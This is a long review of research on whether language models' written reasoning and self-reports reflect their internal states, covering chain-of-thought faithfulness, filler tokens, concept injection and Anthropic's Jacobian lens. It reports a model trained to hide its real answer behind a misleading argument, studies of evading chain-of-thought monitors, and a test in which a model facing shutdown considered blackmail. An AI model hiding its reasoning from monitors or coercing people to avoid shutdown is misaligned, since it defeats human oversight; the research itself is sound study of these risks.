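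| Questions | Accuracy without text | Accuracy with text | Cut changed answer | Mistake changed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Easy school science (ARC) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model's answers depended on its written reasoning for algebra questions but almost not at all for easy science questions. On the logic questions, the reasoning often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy, so a model's answers can depend on its reasoning without becoming much more accurate. Larger models' answers depended less on the reasoning on most tasks. Rewording the reasoning left accuracy about the same, which suggests that the choice of words did not contain hidden information that helped the model answer.

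These tests show whether an answer depends on the text, but not whether the text is accurate. A model may ignore its text and still have gone through the same steps internally, or it may use the text differently from how a reader would. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) produced an example of this different use in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*. They rewarded Qwen3-235B for solving school mathematics problems correctly, and penalised it when a base model could get the answer from its text. It learned to state the right answer early, write a word such as "wait" or "however", and then argue for a wrong answer. The trained model used the word as a cue to return to its first answer. Its answer therefore depended on the text, but a reader who followed the argument would have reached the wrong conclusion.

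Models may also reach an answer before it appears in their text. Baherwani and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which researchers could read a model's final answer from its activations much earlier than a monitor could find it in the text.

### Replacing the text with dots

Lanham and colleagues tested whether written reasoning helps only because each extra token gives the model another forward pass. When they replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, accuracy did not improve, and on some tasks it fell slightly.

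*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that a model can learn to use dots for computation. They trained a small four-layer model to find three strings of digits whose sum in each position ends in zero. For example, 05, 75 and 30 qualify because their first digits add up to 10 and so do their second digits. The model can add one pair of strings at each dot, and a later layer can check whether a third string completes the sum. The model reached perfect accuracy with dots but had low accuracy without them.

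The model learned the method only with the help of examples that wrote out the pair sums independently of one another. Examples in which each step depended on the last, as in ordinary reasoning, did not teach it the method. Dots let a model do more calculations in parallel, but they don't carry results back to the bottom layer. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* shows how much this can matter when an idealised model has to determine whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. The number of written steps needs to grow only in proportion to the string's length, whereas the number of dots would have to grow faster than any fixed power of that length.

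Some recent models benefit from filler text without special training. Baherwani and colleagues had 13 models answer questions without written reasoning, either with no filler or after the numbers 1 to 100. The filler was the same for every question.

| Model | Arithmetic, without → with filler | Four-digit multiplication, without → with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
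| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% → 99.9% | 98.5% → 100.0% |

With filler, Claude Opus 4.6's arithmetic score rose from 61.7 to 91.7 per cent, but the results for that model and GPT-5.5 are less secure because the researchers could not insert the filler themselves. Hidden reasoning also does not explain every gain, since in one setting Qwen3-235B still benefited when the researchers prevented the filler positions from reading the question. *Think Fast* (2026) found practically no effect of filler across a range of benchmarks, although repeating the question moderately helped GPT-5.4 and the Claude Opus models. Filler may help only with certain kinds of problems.

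Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, studied what models compute while processing filler dots. They asked questions such as "What is the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon?" and decoded the activations at each dot as if the model were predicting its next token. In DeepSeek V3, the first number tended to appear at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers usually appeared but the sum did not.

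To check that the model used these activations, Brauer and colleagues transplanted them from one question into another that added the same number to a different fact. The first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates, and the model gave that answer 13 per cent of the time.

They also compared dots with written reasoning on chains of equations. Over the dots, the intermediate values appeared at successive depths in the network, much as they do in a single pass without filler. In written reasoning, each value became readable in the activations just before the model wrote it, so for these problems the order of the text matched the order in which the values appeared. Part of this match is unavoidable, because a model must represent a number in some way to write it. But if the model had worked out the whole chain beforehand, the later values might have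 appeared earlier, although the method could have missed them if they were in another form.

### Two readings of the evidence

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that written reasoning is "neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability". Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argue that the words in the steps need not have their ordinary meaning, even when writing them improves the answer. The model that learned to use "wait" as a private cue fits that description, as does the method in *Thinking Without Words* (2026), which trains tokens with no readable meaning to serve as a reasoning trace.

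METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, is more optimistic. Its *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) recommends treating the text as a scratchpad that helps with memory and planning, not as a narrative about the model's reasoning. METR gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. According to its *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, an automated monitor could almost always tell from the text that the model was using one. *Claude, GPT, and Gemini All Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) reports that Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion that year, that written reasoning is more faithful when the model needs it to complete the task.

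The two sides mostly tested tasks of different difficulty. A model can use "a professor thinks the answer is A" in a single pass, so it does not need to write the hint down. If a clue gives the answer only after a long calculation, the model has to write intermediate results, and those results reveal the clue. Lanham and colleagues found the same contrast between algebra and easy science questions within one model. Barez and colleagues can therefore be right that people should not treat written reasoning in general as an account of how a model reached its answer, and METR can also be right that on hard enough problems the reasoning contains much of what produced the answer.

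However, a problem that one model can solve only by writing out its reasoning may be easy for another. Without writing anything, GPT-5.5 solved almost all of the arithmetic problems and DeepSeek V3.2 solved about a third. Even when a model has to write out a calculation, its written reasoning may leave out why it relied on the clue.

Training can also make the text more informative. Korbak and colleagues point out that when an ordinary model is prompted to reason, its reasoning is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as its other text. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* found that models trained to reason scored much higher than those that were not. When the hint was unethically obtained information, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 43.8 percentage points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

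OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its latest model, GPT-6 Astra, published in September, states, however, that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly and so can add steps of computation without writing them out. The experts it quotes worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that nobody could read a model's reasoning at all.

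### Faithful text and narrative theories of mind

Developers want written reasoning to be faithful, but on some theories of consciousness, unfaithful self-description is normal or even essential. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (Šekrst, 2026) discusses narrative theories, which draw on Dennett and on Michael Gazzaniga's studies of patients with disconnected brain hemispheres. On these theories, conscious experience depends partly on a story a system tells about itself without full access to its own workings. The patient who said he had got up for a Coke was telling such a story. Šekrst argues that training a model to write more faithful reasoning removes the feature that could have made the text a conscious narrative. She does not claim that the theories are true or that any model is conscious, and she does not want developers to compromise safety. She asks them to record such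 training because it changes what later tests for consciousness would measure.

One objection is that the text could match the computation even if the model does not generate the text from it. A model that says Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas may use Texas as an internal step and also mention Texas in its reasoning, only because it learned the internal step and the written one from the same material. Šekrst replies that developers would not rely on a match that nothing ensures, and that ensuring it means generating the text from the computation.

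She also argues that no finite system could report on itself completely, because the report would have to cover the process of reporting, then the process of reporting on that, and so on. Any real account must therefore leave things out, and she concludes that it must distort. But an account can leave things out without distorting what remains, as an underground map does. A model's written reasoning could omit most of the computation and be right about the rest. Developers would then get much of what they want, even though the model would have only partial access to itself. The conflict is sharper if a narrative theory requires a system to invent its reasons, as Gazzaniga's patient did.

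### What would settle the dispute

If difficulty explains the disagreement, researchers should be able to produce both results in one model. They could first measure how often the model can use each hint without writing out its reasoning, keeping the kind of hint the same and varying only how much calculation it requires. The model should begin to reveal the hints in its text at about the point where it can no longer use them without writing. If it reveals hints equally often at every level of difficulty, the wording of the hints or the training of the models would be a better explanation.

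That experiment would not show whether the model uses its written steps to calculate the answer. To test that, researchers would have to change the text and the activations separately, in the same model and on the same problem. Suppose a model solving a chain of equations writes that *y* is 12. In one run, researchers could change the written 12 to 15. In another, they could leave the text alone and alter the earlier activations in which the model worked out *y*, using a transplant like the one Brauer and colleagues performed on dots. If the answer changes only in the first run, the model is calculating with the written number. If it changes only in the second, the written 12 may be a correct report of *y*, but the model calculated its answer without using it.

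## Whether a model's report about itself depends on the state it describes

A language model that calls itself a transformer is right, but it would say so whatever was happening in its activations, because it learned the sentence in training. Training can supply facts like this one, which stay true across conversations, but not facts about what the model will be representing at a particular moment. If a report of a passing state doesn't depend on that state, it can therefore be right only by luck. Researchers can test for this dependence by changing the state and asking the model about it.

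### Adding a concept to the activations

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, ran this test on nine of Anthropic's Claude models, using a method called concept injection. To get a pattern for "bread", for example, the experiment recorded a model's activation just before it replied to "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average activation for 100 other words. Later, in a different conversation, it added the pattern to the model's activations at one layer:

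new activation = old activation + strength × pattern for "bread".

The researchers told the model that they could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half the trials. They then asked whether it detected a thought and, if so, what the thought was about. Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 did best. With the most effective injection strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model, Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, the released models never claimed to detect one.

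A "yes" from Opus 4.1 was therefore strong evidence of an injection, but a "no" was weak evidence against one. If half the trials had injections and all its failures had been denials, the chance of an injection after a denial would still have been 44 per cent.

Lindsey tested whether injections simply make models more inclined to say yes by injecting the same patterns while asking 20 unrelated questions whose answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The models did not say yes more often. The pattern might also have made the model more likely to mention bread, and claiming to detect a thought was the easiest way to do so. Lindsey therefore used a second prompt that let the model name any concept if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected injections in 18 per cent of 50 trials.

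But the ability was fragile. When the prompt did not explain the experiment and only asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injection. Models trained only to predict text were no more likely to report an injection when there was one than when there was none.

### Detecting the thought before naming it

Lindsey counted an answer as a success only if the model's claim to have detected a thought came before the concept's name or in the same phrase. This order matters because the injection continues while the model writes, and it makes the word "bread" more likely. Once "bread" is in the text, the model can infer from it that it is thinking about bread, as any reader could. An answer that begins "Yes, I notice" claims a detection before the text contains that clue. When the injection was at a later layer, models sometimes named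 the concept before saying they had detected it.

Even an answer that doesn't rely on earlier text may involve no recognition. Asked what it is thinking about, a model may begin "I am thinking about" because that is a natural way to reply, and the injected pattern may then produce "bread". The sentence is true and depends on the state, but the model need not have registered the state before producing the word. The question about injected thoughts is harder to answer this way, because a pattern for "bread" does not particularly favour "yes". Lindsey treats this as indirect evidence that the model represents something about its own state, though the experiments do not demonstrate that it does.

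### Two standards for introspection

Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan proposed in 2025 that a model's self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the state to the report. In one of their examples, a model writes a short text and then judges whether its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses among likely tokens, is high or low. A high temperature makes strange wording more likely, and strange wording can lead the model to answer "high". A correct answer meets their standard because the temperature helped cause it.

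Siyuan Song and colleagues objected in the same year that anyone who read the text could make the same inference. They require privileged access, which means that the model must be able to learn about its state more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. Nisbett and Wilson relied on a similar idea when they compared participants with observers. The limit on computation matters because an outsider with a copy of the model and enough time could measure every activation.

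The causal standard is closer to what mirroring requires, because a report can match a state even if an outsider could have worked out the same thing. Comparing the model with an outsider is still a useful check. If the outsider does just as well from the text alone, the model's success is no evidence that its report depended on the state.

### Answers that the input gives away

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, applied this kind of check to experiments that others had taken as evidence of introspection. In one, Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025) measured a model's activations as it read sentences about everyday conduct, some of it wrong. They split the sentences into two groups by where the activations fell along a chosen direction. The model then saw examples labelled by group and had to predict the labels of new sentences. It did well, as if it could read its own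 activations.

Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the vectors for the input words, before any layer of the model had processed them. For labels based on the direction in which the activations varied most, the classifier did at least as well as the model. When they instead used a direction unrelated to whether the conduct was wrong, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have scored by always choosing the more common label.

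They found much the same in a study by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), in which models had to say how strongly they held competing beliefs, for instance that the capital of France is Paris or Rome. Llama 3 70B chose the correct level out of three for the false belief 54 per cent of the time. A classifier given only the vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 55 per cent. The input words alone therefore contain enough information to reach the model's score. This doesn't show that the model ignored its activations. It also doesn't show that the model did badly, because the classifier learned from up to 450 examples and the model from 30.

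### Injections and suggestive prompts

Singh and colleagues accept that concept injection tests for privileged access, because nothing in the text reveals the injected concept. But they object that the injection was the only unusual event in the original trials, so a model could have succeeded by detecting that something was odd. They therefore added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but nothing was injected into its activations. The table gives the models' answers for two of these tests. In the first, the model could only answer "injection" or "nothing".

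| What the researchers did | Gemma 3 27B said "injection" | Llama 3.1 70B said "nothing" | Llama said "injection" | Llama said "prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 10.9% | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Added a suggestive prompt | 48.5% | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Gemma reported an injection more than four times as often after a suggestive prompt as after a real injection. The two-option test is somewhat unfair, though, because a model told to think constantly about sushi could reasonably answer "yes" when asked whether a thought about a concept has been put in its mind.

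On the fairer three-option test, Llama attributed a real injection to the prompt almost as often as it identified it correctly. It answered "injection" more than twice as often after a real injection as after a suggestive prompt. Llama may have been able to tell the two apart, but the injection might also have disturbed it more than the prompt did, which would explain the result just as well. Singh and colleagues report that Llama performed near chance when the instructions were worded differently.

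They could not test Claude because researchers outside Anthropic have no access to its activations. In their main experiments, Llama 3.1 70B detected injections best at layer 2 of 80, whereas Opus 4.1 did best about two-thirds of the way through its layers. A change at layer 2 is close to a change in the input, so it is less surprising that Llama confused the two. The experiments show that the original test can't distinguish detecting an injection from detecting something odd, but they don't show which of these Claude was doing.

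Singh and colleagues also argue that even a model that passed the three-option test might not introspect in the strong sense. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation exceeds a certain size. Its output would depend on the state and could be very reliable, but the rule wouldn't represent the state as a state. In their view, strong introspection requires a representation that is about another representation. Mirroring requires less. A thermometer can give the right temperature without representing its own mercury, and a report could likewise match a state without the model having any idea of itself.

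Models trained to explain activations explain their own activations better than other models can, and some researchers have taken this as a sign of privileged access. Singh and colleagues attribute this advantage to the architecture. A model's layers already work with vectors in its own format, whereas another model first has to learn how that format corresponds to its own. The advantage therefore doesn't require a special faculty for looking inward.

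### Rating a state from 0 to 9

Martorell (2026), in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, studied states that arise in conversation, whereas an injected thought is unlike anything in a model's ordinary use. Models talked to a simulated user for ten turns about subjects such as meal planning, and rated how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were from 0 to 9. For comparison, a probe measured how far the model's activations pointed in a direction that separates, for example, happy responses from sad ones.

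Models tend to give the same digit again and again, so Martorell used the average of the digits weighted by their probabilities. If a model gives 6 a probability of 0.2, 7 a probability of 0.5 and 8 a probability of 0.3, its rating is

0.2 × 6 + 0.5 × 7 + 0.3 × 8 = 7.1.

The first version of the paper concluded that a model's ratings tracked its state before the question was asked. In 40 conversations with a model of 3 billion parameters, the correlations between ratings and probe measurements taken before the question ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. The revised version, based on 100 conversations with each of eight models, found instead that the ratings barely tracked that earlier state. Asking the question shifted the state, and the ratings were related mostly to the state after that shift.

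Even then, a rating was often more closely associated with the probe for a different concept than with the probe for its own. The four ratings at a given turn had an average correlation of 0.23, although the states they were supposed to measure had an average correlation of −0.10 before the question. The models' self-ratings also resembled their ratings of the user, with associations of 0.27 to 0.38. Ratings from larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, were no more specific to the state in question.

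The ratings depended on internal states, because pushing the activations in one of these directions changed the ratings as expected. They therefore met the causal part of Comsa and Shanahan's standard, but they were poor measurements because they also responded to other things, and because taking them changed the state being measured. However, Martorell tried only one wording for each concept, and the probes may measure the emotional tone of the model's text, which may differ from an inner state.

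### The word "loop"

Dadfar (2026) claims in *When Models Examine Themselves* that the words models invent to describe their processing correspond to their activations. The prompt asked models to make 1,000 numbered observations of what happened when they processed the question "What are you?", and to invent words for whatever they found. In 50 runs of Llama 3.1 70B, the number of words such as "loop" and "recursive" had a correlation of 0.44 with a measure of repetition in the activations. In 25 runs where the model wrote about things like roller coasters and knitting, it used these words about nine times as often, but the correlation was only 0.05.

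Even if loop words had tracked Dadfar's measure exactly, "loop" would not have accurately described what it measured. Dadfar reduced each activation to a single number, its length, and calculated how well the length at one token predicted the length at the next, which is called autocorrelation. Autocorrelation is 1, the highest possible value, for lengths of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which never repeat, and −1 for lengths of 1, 5, 1, 5, 1, 5, which form a perfect loop.

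The statistical evidence is also weak. A correlation of 0.44 accounts for about 19 per cent of the variation between runs. The word "pull", which the prompt used for each numbered step, had a correlation of 0.40. With only 50 and 25 runs, a gap as large as that between 0.44 and 0.05 would appear about one time in ten if the true correlations were equal.

The contrast was clearer in a second model, Qwen 2.5 32B. In 50 runs, the use of words such as "mirror" and "reflection" had a correlation of 0.62 with slow fluctuations in activation length, compared with −0.09 in 25 descriptive runs. But the words and the measure both differed from those used for the first model, and Dadfar had not registered either pairing in advance, so Dadfar could have selected pairs that happened to correlate.

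The words may also affect the activations instead of reporting them. "Surge" and similar words correlated with larger peak activations both when Llama examined itself (0.44) and when it described things like ocean waves and financial markets (0.60). Dadfar accepts that this link is not specific to self-examination. The analysis of "loop" compared whole runs, so a run whose text became repetitive could have had both more loop words and steadier activations. Dadfar proposes a better test, which is to check whether autocorrelation rises around the places in a run where the model writes "loop".

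Dadfar also added a direction associated with self-examination to Llama's activations, which made it use more introspective words. Telling Llama that it had no inner life reduced its use of these words by about twice as much. The first result shows that an internal state can influence the style of a self-description, but it doesn't show that the description is accurate. The study is by one independent researcher and uses activations from only two model families, so it needs replication before we can rely on it much.

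### What a successful report conveys

When Opus 4.1 correctly says that it detects a thought about bread, it names a topic that it may not have to read from its own state. Lindsey points out that once a model has registered that something is there, the injection itself makes it likely to talk about bread. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald (2026) go further and argue that models detect an anomaly but cannot reliably identify the concept, so they often guess a common word. If this is right, many reports that begin "Yes" convey only that there is an anomaly.

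Even when part of an answer depends on the state it describes, the rest may be embellishment. Opus 4.1 correctly linked an injected pattern, taken from text in capital letters, to loudness or shouting. It also called the thought "overly intense", which the experiment gives no way to check. In another experiment, Lindsey asked the model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, then wrote an unrelated word, such as "bread", into its reply. When asked whether it had meant to say this, the model usually said it was an accident. If Lindsey had also injected the pattern for "bread" while the model read the sentence, the model was more likely to say it had meant it, and sometimes explained how the sentence had made it think of bread. The claim of intention therefore depended on an earlier state, but the explanation was wrong about the process, because the word had come from the researcher.

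None of the injected patterns stood for a proposition, so these tests could not show whether a model can report how the parts of a thought are arranged. Lindsey leaves that question for later work. A suitable test would inject a pattern for "Ann taught Ben" on some trials and one for "Ben taught Ann" on others. A model that could say only that it was thinking about Ann, Ben and teaching would have reported the topics but not who taught whom.

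The closest thing to a structured report comes from a study by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025), which Singh and colleagues call the most carefully controlled positive result. Plunkett and colleagues trained two versions of GPT-4o to choose between options such as flats or holidays on behalf of 100 imaginary people. Each person had random weights for five attributes. The training data included thousands of choices but not the weights. When asked how heavily they had weighted each attribute, the models gave answers that correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights estimated from their choices. Models without this training gave answers unrelated to those weights.

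Such a report has five parts, each corresponding to an attribute that affects the model's choices. But as Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge, training may have stored the attribute weights as facts about the model, which it could later recall without observing any particular decision. The report also gives only a weight for each attribute. It leaves out how the model combines them and whether it considers them one at a time or all together.

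## Which internal states a model can put into words

A model can report an internal state only if that state can influence the words it uses to describe itself. Most states influence its output in other ways. For example, a model that writes lines of equal width has to track how many characters are on each line, even if it never mentions a number. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a way to find the states a model can name. Most of the experiments in their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

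### The Jacobian lens

The researchers call their method the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. They make one lens for each layer of the model.

1. They take the activation at one token in a text and calculate how a tiny change to each of its numbers would change the model's last-layer vectors, both at that token and at every later one.
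2. They do this for many tokens in 1,000 texts and average the results, which gives a single matrix for the layer.
3. To read a new activation, they multiply it by this matrix, rescale it, and multiply it by the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its last vector into a score for every token.
4. They sort the scores and read the tokens at the top.

The result is a list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later. Each word has its own vector at each layer. Suppose an activation had only two numbers. If raising the first by 0.01 raised the later score for "spider" by 0.03 on average, and raising the second by 0.01 lowered that score by 0.01, the vector for "spider" would be (3, −1). An activation of (2, 1) would then give "spider" a score of 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5. If the vector for "ant" were (1, 2), "ant" would score 4 and come lower in the list.

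The averaging matters because a state's effect in one text can differ from its usual effect. When a model reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a stronger representation of a spider makes the model more likely to write "8". In most other texts, the same representation would make it more likely to write "spider" at some point. Averaging over many texts leaves mostly this general effect, so the lens gives the name of the concept rather than the output it leads to in a particular text.

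An older method, the logit lens, skips the averaged matrix and treats each activation as if it came from the last layer. Brauer and colleagues read activations in a similar way to study filler dots. The logit lens and the Jacobian lens agree closely in late layers, but the Jacobian lens gives readable words earlier in the network.

### The J-space

A model's vocabulary contains more tokens than an activation has numbers, so there are many ways to write an activation as a sum of word vectors. The researchers narrow the choice by allowing only a few word vectors, usually no more than 25, and only positive amounts of each. The J-space is the set of all vectors they can build this way. Any activation has a J-space part, which is the nearest vector in that set, and a remainder.

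Coherent words appear from a little over a third of the way through the model's layers until shortly before the end. Earlier layers mostly give noise, and the last few give the next token. In the middle layers, about 25 word vectors are typically active at once, but they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations.

To test whether this small part matters, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "soccer". When they swapped the "soccer" vector with the "rugby" vector, the model said it had thought of rugby. They then used the method from Lindsey's injection experiments to make patterns for whole concepts without the lens. They split each pattern into its J-space part and the remainder. The J-space part held 6 to 7 per cent of a pattern's variance, so they rescaled every change to the same size before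 comparing the effects.

A second experiment used questions with an unstated middle step, such as the spider in the question about legs. The researchers made a pattern for each middle step by averaging activations from several prompts that implied it through different clues.

| What the researchers exchanged | Naming an item: new item among the top five answers | Two-step question: top answer changed to match |
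|---|---|---|
| Word vectors from the lens | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the pattern | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of the pattern | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space words held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The first column is partly to be expected, because the method selects vectors that make the model write particular words. The second column is more informative, because the model never writes the middle step. Exchanging "spider" for "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6. Exchanging the middle steps worked at earlier layers than exchanging the answers themselves, which suggests that the model represents the spider before it has the number, and that the effect doesn't just come from some "8" in the vector for "spider".

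The same exchange can also change the answers to several kinds of question. With "China" in place of "France", the model gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the exchange worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the change. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. Where it works, the vector behaves like a constituent in the language-of-thought sense, because it keeps its identity in different uses.

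### Using a number without naming it

To see how the model handles line width, the researchers gave it a passage with lines of about equal length and set it three tasks. They also tried changing the lens's vectors by replacing every number in the forties with the corresponding number in the sixties.

| Task | Numbers in the lens | Normal result | Result after the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | None | Line breaks in about the right place | No change |
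| Give the number of characters | At 20 positions | "46" | "65" |
| Give the first letter of that number | At more than 20 positions | "F" | "S" |

The results were similar across eleven passages. The model needs the line's length for all three tasks, but the length enters the J-space only when the question requires the model to name it or work something out from it. Likewise, the word "adjective" did not appear in the lens when a model correctly continued a sentence with an adjective, but it did when the researchers asked what part of speech would come next.

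The model's report of "46" is accurate and depends on an internal state. But that state is there because someone asked, and Martorell's ratings had a similar problem. The report would also be a misleading explanation of where the model breaks its lines, because changing the number in the J-space doesn't affect the breaks.

A word can also be in the J-space without affecting the current task. While the model continued a Spanish passage, the lens showed "Spanish", but exchanging it for "French" left the model writing fluent Spanish. The same exchange did change the model's answer when it had to name the language, and when it had to name a famous author who wrote in that language, its answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. So even a correct list of the words in the J-space does not show which of them affect what the model is doing.

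Anthropic invited the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, whose theory of consciousness inspired much of the research, to respond to the paper. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they compare the gap between what the model does and what it can report to choice blindness in people, and to the model that described carrying a 1 when it added 36 and 59. They add that nobody has yet documented this gap well enough in the J-space. The line-width experiment comes close, but the researchers did not ask the model to explain its line breaks.

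The researchers also removed the ten strongest word vectors at each token, except those for words the model was about to write. In the most severe version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model could still judge the sentiment of a text or find an answer in a passage. It did much better on school mathematics problems when it could write out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly. The written steps apparently held what the model would otherwise have had to keep in its J-space, which supports the view that words can be part of the thinking.

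Removing these vectors also made the model's descriptions of its own experience flatter and more mechanical. But it had the same effect on the model's description of a person opening a letter from someone they had not heard from in years. The J-space seems to help the model write about experience in general, so the result is no special evidence that the model's descriptions of its own experience are accurate.

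### Many words at once, steps in sequence

Twenty-five active words may not represent 25 separate ideas. The researchers gave the model lists of 80 words and checked at each comma which of them the lens showed. When the words were unrelated, the lens showed only about six of those already read, with one or two at any single layer. When the words were all animals, it showed nearly the whole list after the first few, including animals the model had not read yet. The model apparently represented the category through many of its members. When the list switched to colours, the animals soon disappeared. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that the J-space may hold a single state of mind with many facets, not dozens of separate contents.

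Diderot said that the ideas in one state of mind have no order. Similarly, the words that the lens gives for a single activation are ranked by strength but have no order in time or in a sentence.

Calculations are different because some steps need the results of others. Claude Opus 4.5 answered "(4 + 17) × 2 + 7" with 49, without writing any working. At the last token of the question, 21, 42 and 49 all began to rise in the lens's ranking after about the first third of the layers. They separated about 71 per cent of the way through, with 21 reaching the top first, 42 roughly 8 per cent of the layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. When the researchers transplanted activations, the same depths mattered for the answer.

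The report "I added 4 and 17, doubled the result and added 7" would therefore list the steps in the order in which the model's results came to the top across the layers at a single token. But the three results rose together at first, so the steps may have overlapped. When the model added 36 and 59, by contrast, neither path had to come first.

A calculation such as (4 + 17) × (2 + 7) would test this explanation. Neither 21 nor 9 depends on the other, so both could rise at the same layers, although a description of the calculation would have to mention one first. If 21 always rose first, the model might be following the order of the text even though the arithmetic does not require it.

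A model can also plan a later word before it writes an earlier one. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight" at the start of the next line, which the model ended with "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the model wrote "morning light", so the planned rhyme had changed the word before it, as "rabbit" did in the earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

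### What the list leaves out

A lens readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them. The researchers acknowledge that the model may well organise these concepts in ways that a list cannot reveal. In the tensor product example, the matrices for "Ann taught Ben" and "Ben taught Ann" were [1 0; 0 1] and [0 1; 1 0]. Multiplying either one by (1, 1) gives (1, 1), which is Ann plus Ben. A reader with only that result would conclude that the state held two names and no roles, even though the roles were there. Dawlah and colleagues saw roles disappear in much this way when they read activations as lists of words.

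The list also leaves out the model's attitude to what it represents. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that discovered that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down. Before the model replied, the lens showed words such as "leverage", "threatening" and "murder". The researchers interpret this as the model considering coercion. The words alone would fit equally well if the model were recognising a temptation it would reject, and it attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. Chalmers's proposed thought log would have to distinguish between the two.

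The basic lens is also limited by its vocabulary, since it can show only concepts that have a one-token name. "Prompt injection", an attempt to manipulate a model through text it reads, appears as "prompt" and "injection", which a human reader has to combine. The researchers propose extensions for longer phrases but expect these can be improved. In another invited commentary, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long point out that a model might have a single representation for "sheepdog", or separate ones for a dog that does something and a dog that has something done to it. The lens could show "dog" for any of these.

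In the third commentary, Neel Nanda, who leads research on the inner workings of language models at Google DeepMind, gives an example of how much the vocabulary matters. In preliminary experiments with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, he applied the lens to Qwen 3.6 27B, which has single tokens for some whole Chinese phrases. Phrases meaning "what does it mean" appeared when the model processed puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous text. When the team weakened the corresponding internal patterns, the model was less likely to recognise the kind of text it was given. It normally explained the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", but in one run with the patterns weakened, it praised the nutritional value of eggs. Nanda suspects that English-language models have similar patterns, which the lens misses because English has no single token for them.

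### Whether models think in words

The researchers suggest that words may have a privileged place in a model's thinking. A model can act only by producing tokens, so storing intermediate results in a form close to the words it might use may be efficient. Much of its input is also text. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares the J-space to the way some people "think in words" without saying them aloud. If the explanation is right, a model that can also generate images might develop a visual part of its workspace.

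However, the lens may find words only because it is designed to look for them. The two-step experiment partly answers this objection, because the researchers made its patterns without the lens and the J-space part still had most of the effect. But some important patterns may not correspond to any single word. The researchers found some evidence of this when they used a different method to divide activations into features. In some middle layers, the next layer amplified certain features even more strongly than it amplified the word vectors. The researchers think this suggests that the lens only approximates the representations the model uses.

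A vector that the lens labels with an English word may also represent something less specific than that word. When the researchers asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the lens showed the English word "big" as well as the Chinese one. Replacing the vectors for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". Nanda warns that common English words may rank highly partly because they are common. Even if the interpretation is right, the vector seems to stand for a concept that the model can express in either language. Silent English sentences would also need grammar and word order, and the lens shows neither.

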